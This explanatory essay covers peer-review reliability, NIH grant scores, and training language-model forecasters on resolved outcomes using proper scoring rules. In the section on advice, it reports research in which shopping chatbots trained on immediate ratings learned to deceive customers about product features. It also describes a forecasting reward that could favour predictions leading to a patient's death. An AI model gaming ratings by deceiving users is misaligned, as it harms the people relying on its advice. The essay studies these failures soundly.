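Noise in the scores weakens the correlation in both groups. Given the 0.55 correlation between committees, a correlation of 0.30 between scores and citations would rise to about 0.40 if scores were perfectly repeatable (0.30 / √0.55). Noise weakens the correlation more among accepted papers, where there is less real variation to detect. Under the same assumptions, one committee's scores for the papers it accepted would correlate at only about 0.31 with the other committee's scores. They would probably not predict citations much better than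 that.

Later studies of accepted papers mostly find a weak correlation instead of none. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports 0.15 for 4,920 ICLR papers and between 0.09 and 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Each NeurIPS year has more than 2,000 papers in the sample, so these small correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found much higher correlations in its ICLR papers, 0.43 for accepted and 0.41 for rejected ones, but it also cites an analysis of ICLR 2020 that found only 0.17 and 0.22. The correlation seems to depend a good deal on which papers researchers include. The claim that reviewers can't rank good papers at all is probably too strong.

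### Whether citations measure quality

A low correlation could also arise because citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. A careful paper in a small field can get fewer citations than a mediocre paper on a fashionable topic. When *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* split the 2023 ICLR papers by field, the correlation with scores became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Citations also leave out other kinds of influence, such as companies using a method.

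The 2014 reviewers answered a yes-or-no question about whether the paper might have a major impact. This was separate from their main score, which wasn't meant to predict citations. According to the instructions, the two could conflict, because a technically strong paper might lead to little further research and a flawed one might open up a new direction. Among accepted papers, the impact answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations.

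How well reviewers predict success depends on how success is measured. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how disruptive ICLR papers were, meaning roughly how far they redirected later work. Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between this measure and review scores was −0.003. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers can't fully explain this, because the 13,716 rejected papers were about as disruptive on average. Reviewers may be unable to recognise disruptive work, or the measure may not capture much that they care about.

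Authors may know things about their papers that reviewers don't. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to ICML 2023, a third large machine-learning conference. Su and colleagues then counted the papers' citations over the next 16 months. The table compares each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

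| | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences by author's ranking were statistically significant. Each comparison is between papers by the same author, so the author's fame can't explain these differences. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, although reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

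This is some evidence that papers differ in ways reviewers miss. But authors may also spend more time promoting the paper they like best, which would partly make their ranking come true. Su and colleagues found that self-citation did not explain the result, but promotion through talks or social media still could. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

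### Grant scores that predict averages better than individuals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also relies on reviewers' scores, and two studies of the same data seem to give different answers on whether these predict success. The NIH gives each grant application a percentile, with 0 as the best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the year, the reviewing committee and the applicant's record, they found that a percentile one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link therefore did not just reflect reviewers rewarding people who had already been successful. Li and Agha looked only at funded grants because the money itself helps people publish.

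Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse percentiles. Percentiles explained about 1% of the variance in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half has a better percentile than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

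Fang and colleagues emphasise the narrower range, which does reduce how much a score can explain. But the studies also measure predictive success differently, and their results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point still corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations. Percentiles in this range have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so a typical difference in score corresponds to about 54 citations. That is a lot compared with the average of 291 citations per grant in Li and Agha's data. However, the standard deviation of citations between grants was 574. Dividing 54 by 574 and squaring the result gives about 1% of the variance.

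An agency that funds thousands of grants can therefore gain something by following the scores, even though a score hardly helps predict how any one grant will turn out. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery. This would save reviewers' time, and applicants might find it more honest. But it would give up the average gain Li and Agha found, which was steepest among the best scores.

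Their data may also exaggerate that gain a little. Fang and colleagues note that researchers now cite more papers than they did in 1980, and that recent grants tend to have better percentiles because funding has become more competitive. Together, these trends would produce a correlation between percentiles and citations even if reviewers couldn't tell which grants were more promising. Li and Agha's comparisons within the same year should largely avoid this problem.

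### Misjudging a paper and weighing its merits differently

Two reviewers can disagree because one of them has made a mistake. After the 2021 experiment, area chairs described cases in which only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Whether a proof is valid has a right answer, and whether someone has already published the same idea mostly does too. Reviewers who learned what they had missed would probably want to change their scores.

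Reviewers can also agree about everything in a paper and still recommend different decisions. Suppose both give it 8 out of 10 for soundness and 4 for novelty. One gives soundness 70% of the weight, for an overall score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The other gives novelty 70% of the weight and gets 5.2. If the conference accepts papers that score at least 6, only the first reviewer will recommend acceptance, and rechecking the paper's proof won't resolve the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that such differences explain some of the inconsistency in 2014, when reviewers had to combine quality, clarity, originality and significance into a single number. They recommend asking for separate scores and having the programme committee agree on how to combine them.

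In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018), Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia propose estimating a common weighting from the reviews themselves. Each review contains scores for several criteria and an overall recommendation. Their method finds one rule for turning criterion scores into recommendations that matches all the reviewers' recommendations as closely as possible. The only restriction is that a better score on a criterion may never lower the recommendation. The conference then replaces each reviewer's recommendation with the one the rule gives for that reviewer's criterion scores, so the two reviewers in the example would end up with the same number.

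"As close as possible" can mean different things. Suppose three reviewers give identical criterion scores but recommend 8, 7 and 3. For those criterion scores, a rule that minimises the total error would recommend 7, the median, and one that minimises the total squared error would recommend 6, the average. If the cut-off is 6.5, the choice of rule decides whether the paper gets in. There is no answer key to show which rule is right, so Noothigattu and colleagues choose between such rules based on which desirable properties they have. One such property, as the later paper *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) describes it, is that if all reviewers give a paper the same overall recommendation, the final score should match it.

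The method deals only with differences in weighting. A reviewer who overlooked the broken proof will still give the paper 8 for soundness, and the common rule will carry that mistake into the overall score. The rule also can't show that the reviewers' usual weighting is correct. If most of them undervalue novelty, the method will apply that preference to the other reviewers' scores too.

Some of the differences may be worth keeping. Cortes and Lawrence would rather reviewers made different mistakes than the same ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. Another committee may then accept an unusual paper that the first one rejected. But a common weighting seems fairer to authors, whose results otherwise depend on which reviewers they get. Both arguments are about how a conference should treat people, so measuring the papers better won't settle them.

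### Whether paper quality is one quantity

If quality were a single quantity, the different scores that reviewers give would all be measurements of it, some noisier than others. We can test this roughly with the 2014 data, in which reviewers rated quality, impact and their confidence in their own review. The last column below shows the correlations we would expect if all three scores and citations reflected one underlying quantity, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation about restriction of range.

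| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers | Expected if there is one quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The committees agreed most on quality scores, but these predicted citations worst. Confidence scores predicted citations best, although they are supposed to describe the reviewer rather than the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite. The standard errors of the citation correlations are about 0.05, so the pattern could be partly due to chance. But it is easier to explain if papers differ in several qualities, including clarity, than if they differ in only one.

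Researchers who build AI reviewers face the same question when they choose a standard to judge them by. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested five ways of using language models to judge ICLR papers. Human scores predicted citations better (a correlation of 0.57) than the best AI method did (0.38). The five methods ranked differently against reviewers' scores, citations and the conference's decisions, and none was best on all three. We would expect noise alone to change the rankings somewhat, even if all three targets measured the same thing, but noise would be a less plausible explanation if the rankings still differed with many more papers.

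Among weak papers, quality behaves somewhat like a single quantity. A false theorem or a result everybody already knows is a good reason to reject a paper under almost any weighting of the criteria, and reviewers' scores were more clearly related to citations among the rejected papers than among the accepted ones. Among papers without such flaws, "quality" seems to name several things that reviewers trade off differently. Each may be partly a matter of fact, and a second committee can help find errors in judging it. But if one sound paper is more original and another is clearer, there may be no fact about which is better until somebody decides what the conference is for.

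## Forecasts and advice: waiting for the outcome and using it as a reward

Anyone can check a forecast that a central bank will cut interest rates in March by waiting until April to see whether it did. They don't have to decide what they value first, as conference organisers do before they can say which of two sound papers is better. Developers have begun to train language models on outcomes like this one. A model's reward then depends on what happened rather than on what raters thought of its answer, so sounding confident or writing at length doesn't raise the reward.

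### Learning from questions that have resolved

Most developers use past questions, which already have answers, and hide from the model everything published after a chosen date. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gathered news headlines from before it. Training then repeats four steps:

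1. The model reads the question and the headlines, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this several times, and its forecasts differ because its writing is partly random.
2. A program scores each forecast against the outcome.
3. The training algorithm makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.
4. The model moves on to the next question in date order. It never sees a question twice, because it would start to memorise the answers.

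The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The reward is minus the Brier score.

This reward makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance. The expected score for a forecast of *p* is then

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

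The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and any forecast other than 0.7 has a higher expected penalty. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability is always the single best choice. Some scores that look sensible aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*, a forecast of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

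A proper score also rewards research. Suppose that reading one more article would reveal, with equal probability, that the chance is really 95% or 45%. The expected score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55.

### How slowly outcomes teach

One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. If the true chance is 0.7, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 have expected Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22 (lower is better). The worse forecast gets the better score when the event happens (0.04 against 0.09), which is 70% of the time, and the worse score when it doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). The difference averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. The average difference equals two standard errors when 2 × 0.092 / √*n* = 0.01, which requires about 340 independent questions. Even then, the measured difference would reach two standard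 errors only about half the time.

If the true chance is *q* and one forecast is wrong by *d*, the number of questions needed to tell it from the right one is

*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*².

With *q* at 0.7, an error of 0.4 takes about 21 questions to detect, but an error of 0.02 takes 8,400. Outcomes can therefore correct a bad forecaster much faster than a good one. Real questions are also rarely independent. A hundred questions about one election may resolve together and provide little more information than a few separate events would.

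Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this noise among the main obstacles to training forecasters. Another is that a model can earn good rewards without reasoning well. On a yes-or-no question, a model with a silly argument for the right side gets the same reward as one with a good argument. Bad reasoning is less likely to be rewarded when the model has to produce the solution to a mathematics problem.

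### Keeping later information out

Training on past questions works only if the model can't find out what happened. According to Lee and colleagues, several claims in 2024 that language models forecast nearly as well as the best people were unsound for this reason. In some studies, the events had happened before the model's training data ended, so it could remember them. In others, the model's web searches returned pages written after the event.

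The choice of questions can reveal the answer. A question like "Will the minister resign before December?" may resolve in June if she resigns then, but it can't resolve as "no" until December. Of these questions, a researcher who collects resolved ones in July will therefore find only those with the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used another language model to look for headlines that contained information from after the forecast date.

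Keeping out later information is harder when the model does its own research. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model that could search the web, read pages and look up financial data. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cut-off and had a language model check what remained. The filters also removed useful pages. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Two of its searches returned nothing, the filter rejected a Wikipedia page for mentioning a later date, and Claude then ran out of searches. It forecast 35%, while Polymarket's price implied 11%, and no meeting took place.

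When a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet, the outcomes can't leak to it. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software wrote questions from 72 websites each day, kept 500 and asked a model to forecast events due to resolve the next day. It stored the forecasts overnight, then looked up the outcomes and updated the model. On average, the software couldn't retrieve outcomes in time for 35.65% of the questions, and the researchers dropped them.

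Dropping questions could bias the model if one answer arrives sooner than the other. Suppose half of the events happen, and the software finds the outcome for 80% of those that do but only 50% of those that don't. Events that happened would then make up 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%, of the training questions. Even with a score that rewards honest forecasts, the model would learn to forecast too high on other questions. The live approach also depends on questions that resolve very quickly, which may need different skills from forecasts about the next decade.

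### What the experiments found

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used software to generate 5,120 training questions from news articles, and a language model with access to later news to decide how each had turned out. The reward was the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. When an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores about −6.9, while a forecast of 50% scores about −0.7.

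The table shows Brier scores from three of the experiments. The comparison models are OpenAI's o1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.5, in that order.

| Experiment | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 | – |
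| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 500 generated by software | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 | – |
| Afifi and colleagues (2026) | 265 from Polymarket | – | 0.254 | 0.256 | 0.189 |

The 2025 score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts from a model trained on 100,000 extra questions generated by software. Its lead over o1 was statistically significant. Another version trained on the same questions scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1's score.

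Both versions were clearly less accurate than the market price, but they could still be used to find mistakes in it. In a simulation, placing one small bet on every question, on whichever side the seven combined forecasts implied was underpriced, made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced at 40% to 60%.

Afifi and colleagues correctly report that their model finished ahead of every leading model they tested, but all of these models, including theirs, scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The researchers also counted a refusal to answer as 0.25, so a model that never answered would have come first. They made the test hard by leaving out questions on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189 on the same questions. When the models could see the price, they all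 scored between 0.186 and 0.215.

The training did improve the model's *calibration*, or how well its probabilities match the share of events that happen. The average mismatch fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and searched less. However, its forecasts on these questions were still no better than chance.

Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, saved a version of each model every day, and then tested every version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. However, the models could consult prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up other people's forecasts.

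Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, asked a model to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, doing new research each time. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it isn't comparable with the ones in the table. Training reduced it from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. A model trained on only one date per event reached 0.668, so the extra dates helped, even though the 3,965 training forecasts covered only 1,028 events.

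Ye and colleagues tested separately how much the model's research and its forecasting had improved. They had four models, including the trained one, make forecasts from the articles the trained model had found and from those the untrained model had found. The trained model's articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models used the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and it still won by 0.035 when neither had any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, and a good part of it came from better default guesses.

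### Why some models drifted to certainty

Training can distort a proper score, so using one doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. In one version of the 2025 experiment, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One answer reads "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

The cause was a common step in which the training algorithm compares several answers to one question and divides the differences in their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. Take an event with a true chance of 70% and two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.04, so the forecast of 0.8 is 0.025 above their average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.64, and 0.8 is 0.075 below average. The expected push towards 0.8 is

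0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005,

so the algorithm correctly favours 0.7. But the standard deviation is 0.025 in the first case and 0.075 in the second. After the division, 0.8 counts as 1 above average or 1 below it, and the expected push becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The same happens with 0.8 and 0.9, and so on up to 100%. The division removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong, which is the part of the Brier score that makes honesty pay.

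When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers then contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Ye and colleagues proved a more general version of the result for questions with more than two answers, where the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. In their experiments, models trained with the division chose the right answer about as often as the others but gave worse probabilities, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

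### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, Cassi AI's, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to using the 2024 predictions as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute has planned a new round with people.

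The gap between human forecasters and AI systems is also small when they answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This lead was far from statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal cup of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

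"Indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal, since small differences in skill can take thousands of questions to detect. Still, the change since 2025 is large. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks that they are close. (He has since been working with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

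### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Sometimes people see the same event and still disagree about the outcome. In 2025 Polymarket users bet more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers, without a tie. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit. Polymarket's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and users disputed whether there was one. Disputes on Polymarket go to a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, weighted by how much each has staked. The voters decided that he had not worn a suit.

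The dispute was about where the category "suit" ends, as with the cell that is halfway through dividing, so better photographs would not have settled it. The voting system also gave voters a reason to guess what others would say, because those in the minority lose a small part of their stake. A voter who was sure it was a suit but expected to be outvoted could save money by voting "no".

A language model trained on this question would learn how Polymarket resolves disputes, not what counts as a suit. One such case hardly matters among 10,000, but frequent errors would change what the model learns. If a resolver gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, an event with a true chance of 99% will be recorded as happening only about 94% of the time, and a proper score will train the model to forecast 94%. Consistent errors are worse. In the 2026 experiment, a language model decided the outcomes, and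 Turtel and colleagues treat its mistakes as noise. But if that model usually counted an announced policy as an enacted one, the forecaster would learn to do the same, and its test scores would still look good if the same model decided the test outcomes.

### Advice and the path not taken

Advice is harder to score than a forecast because we see what happened to the person who took it, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose a doctor advises an operation, and the patient has it and survives. His survival shows that the forecast "he will survive the operation" was right, but whether he should have had the operation depends partly on what would have happened without it, which we can't observe.

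Luck makes single cases even less informative. If 90% of patients survive with the operation and 80% without it, most patients who refuse it will live and may conclude that the doctor was wrong. Comparing patients who chose the operation with those who refused it could mislead, because sicker patients may choose differently. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, and with 100 patients in each group, the expected difference of 10 percentage points would be about two standard errors. But the trial would show only which advice is better on average, and that may not be the better advice for an individual patient.

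The adviser may also influence the outcome. Lee and colleagues name self-fulfilling predictions as a challenge for AI forecasters, and a proper score can make them worse. Suppose doctors use a model's forecast to decide whether to continue intensive care. If the model forecasts a 60% chance of survival, they continue, and the patient has a 60% chance. If it forecasts 2%, they stop, and the chance falls to 2%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier score is 0.24 for the first and about 0.02 for the second. Training on this reward would favour the forecast that leads to the patient's death, because death is easier to predict once treatment stops. The questions used for training are about past events, so the model's forecasts can't affect the outcomes, and the problem would appear only when people started to act on them.

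People may also disagree about which outcome counts. We can check whether the patient was alive after a year and how many days he spent in hospital. But his own judgment may be the only answer to whether four extra months of life were worth the pain. Another patient with the same result could reasonably judge differently, and so could the same patient on a better day. If he told the doctor beforehand that he cared most about attending his daughter's wedding, whether he attended is a fair test of the advice. But people often don't know what they want until they have lived with the result, and we can't ask those who died.

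### Asking for feedback after the consequences

If people have to judge advice, they can at least wait until they know more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers in an online shop. A customer who rates the conversation straight away doesn't yet know what the product is like, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by suggesting that a television has a feature it lacks. In their experiments, ordinary training on immediate ratings encouraged this kind of deception.

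Liang and colleagues instead collect the rating after the consequences of the advice are known. Waiting for real customers would be slow, so they used a language model to simulate what happened next, such as the customer buying the television and discovering that the feature is missing. A simulated customer then rated the advice. In tests with people, chatbots trained on these later ratings helped users achieve their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users were more satisfied with them.

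The result is encouraging for tasks in which people give their approval before the facts are known. However, the simulation could supply those facts because the researchers had defined the products and knew their features. To simulate the results of an operation, the language model would have to know how well the operation works, which is often the patient's question. If it overestimated the benefits, it would simulate patients who were too pleased with the results, and the chatbot would learn to recommend too many operations.

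People who judge advice by its outcome also usually don't see how the alternatives would have turned out. A customer whose television works may be happy with it, although a cheaper one would have suited her better. Researchers can reveal the products she didn't buy in a simulation, as Liang and colleagues did in one version of theirs, but real customers seldom find out. They may also give too much weight to luck. Someone who was advised to bet his savings on a coin toss and won would probably rate the advice highly, even though it was terrible.

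### Questions that resolve too late

For questions that resolve in fifty years, forecasters can't wait for the outcome to be rewarded. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding them for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. The organisers of the extinction tournament used a version of this. If you know nothing about how the other group might go wrong, your best prediction of their answer is your own estimate of the truth. The other group faces the same incentive, so both have a reason to estimate the truth as well as they can.

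When Karger and colleagues tried this on questions that did resolve, the forecasts were about as accurate as those made under a proper score. They also used it to estimate how many deaths different pandemic policies would prevent. No outcome could settle that directly, because a country can't both adopt a policy and not adopt it.

The method fails when a forecaster expects the others to share a mistake. A forecaster who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 3% does best by answering 3%. An original argument can earn a reward only if the forecaster expects the others to find it too. The test on resolved questions is reassuring about ordinary errors, but it can't show whether skilled forecasters share a blind spot about events with no precedent.

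Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, found a way to reward people for giving answers they expect to be unpopular. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* rewards accurate predictions, and it gives each person an additional score of

ln(actual share who gave your answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if it is rare.

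Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) 60% say yes and predict that 90% will agree. The other 40% say no, but they know that many people get this wrong and predict that 70% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is about 15.5%. The actual share is 40%, so everyone who said no gets a score of ln(0.40 / 0.155), or about 0.95. The same calculation for "yes" gives about −0.30. Prelec and colleagues later used this pattern to find correct answers, by choosing whichever answer was more popular than people predicted.

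The incentive to be honest comes from how people should reason about others. If you hold an opinion, that is some evidence that other people hold it too. People who don't hold it lack this evidence, so you should expect them to underestimate how common it is. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, honesty is also your best choice. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs and reason correctly from them. Real groups may not meet those conditions, and people could also do well by coordinating on dishonest answers.

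The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. It picked out Harrisburg as the right answer because the people who knew it also knew that others would get it wrong. The answer of the seven Guatemalan informants who called polio contagious might have been picked out too, but only if they had realised they were in the minority. If everybody believes the same falsehood, their predictions of each other's answers won't reveal it.

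Both methods also work on questions that may have no right answer, such as whether one poem is better than another, but their scores would not answer the question. Reciprocal scoring would reward people for accurately predicting how another group will rate the two poems. With the truth serum, people would give their own preference and guess how many readers share it, and the method would reward them for stating that preference honestly.
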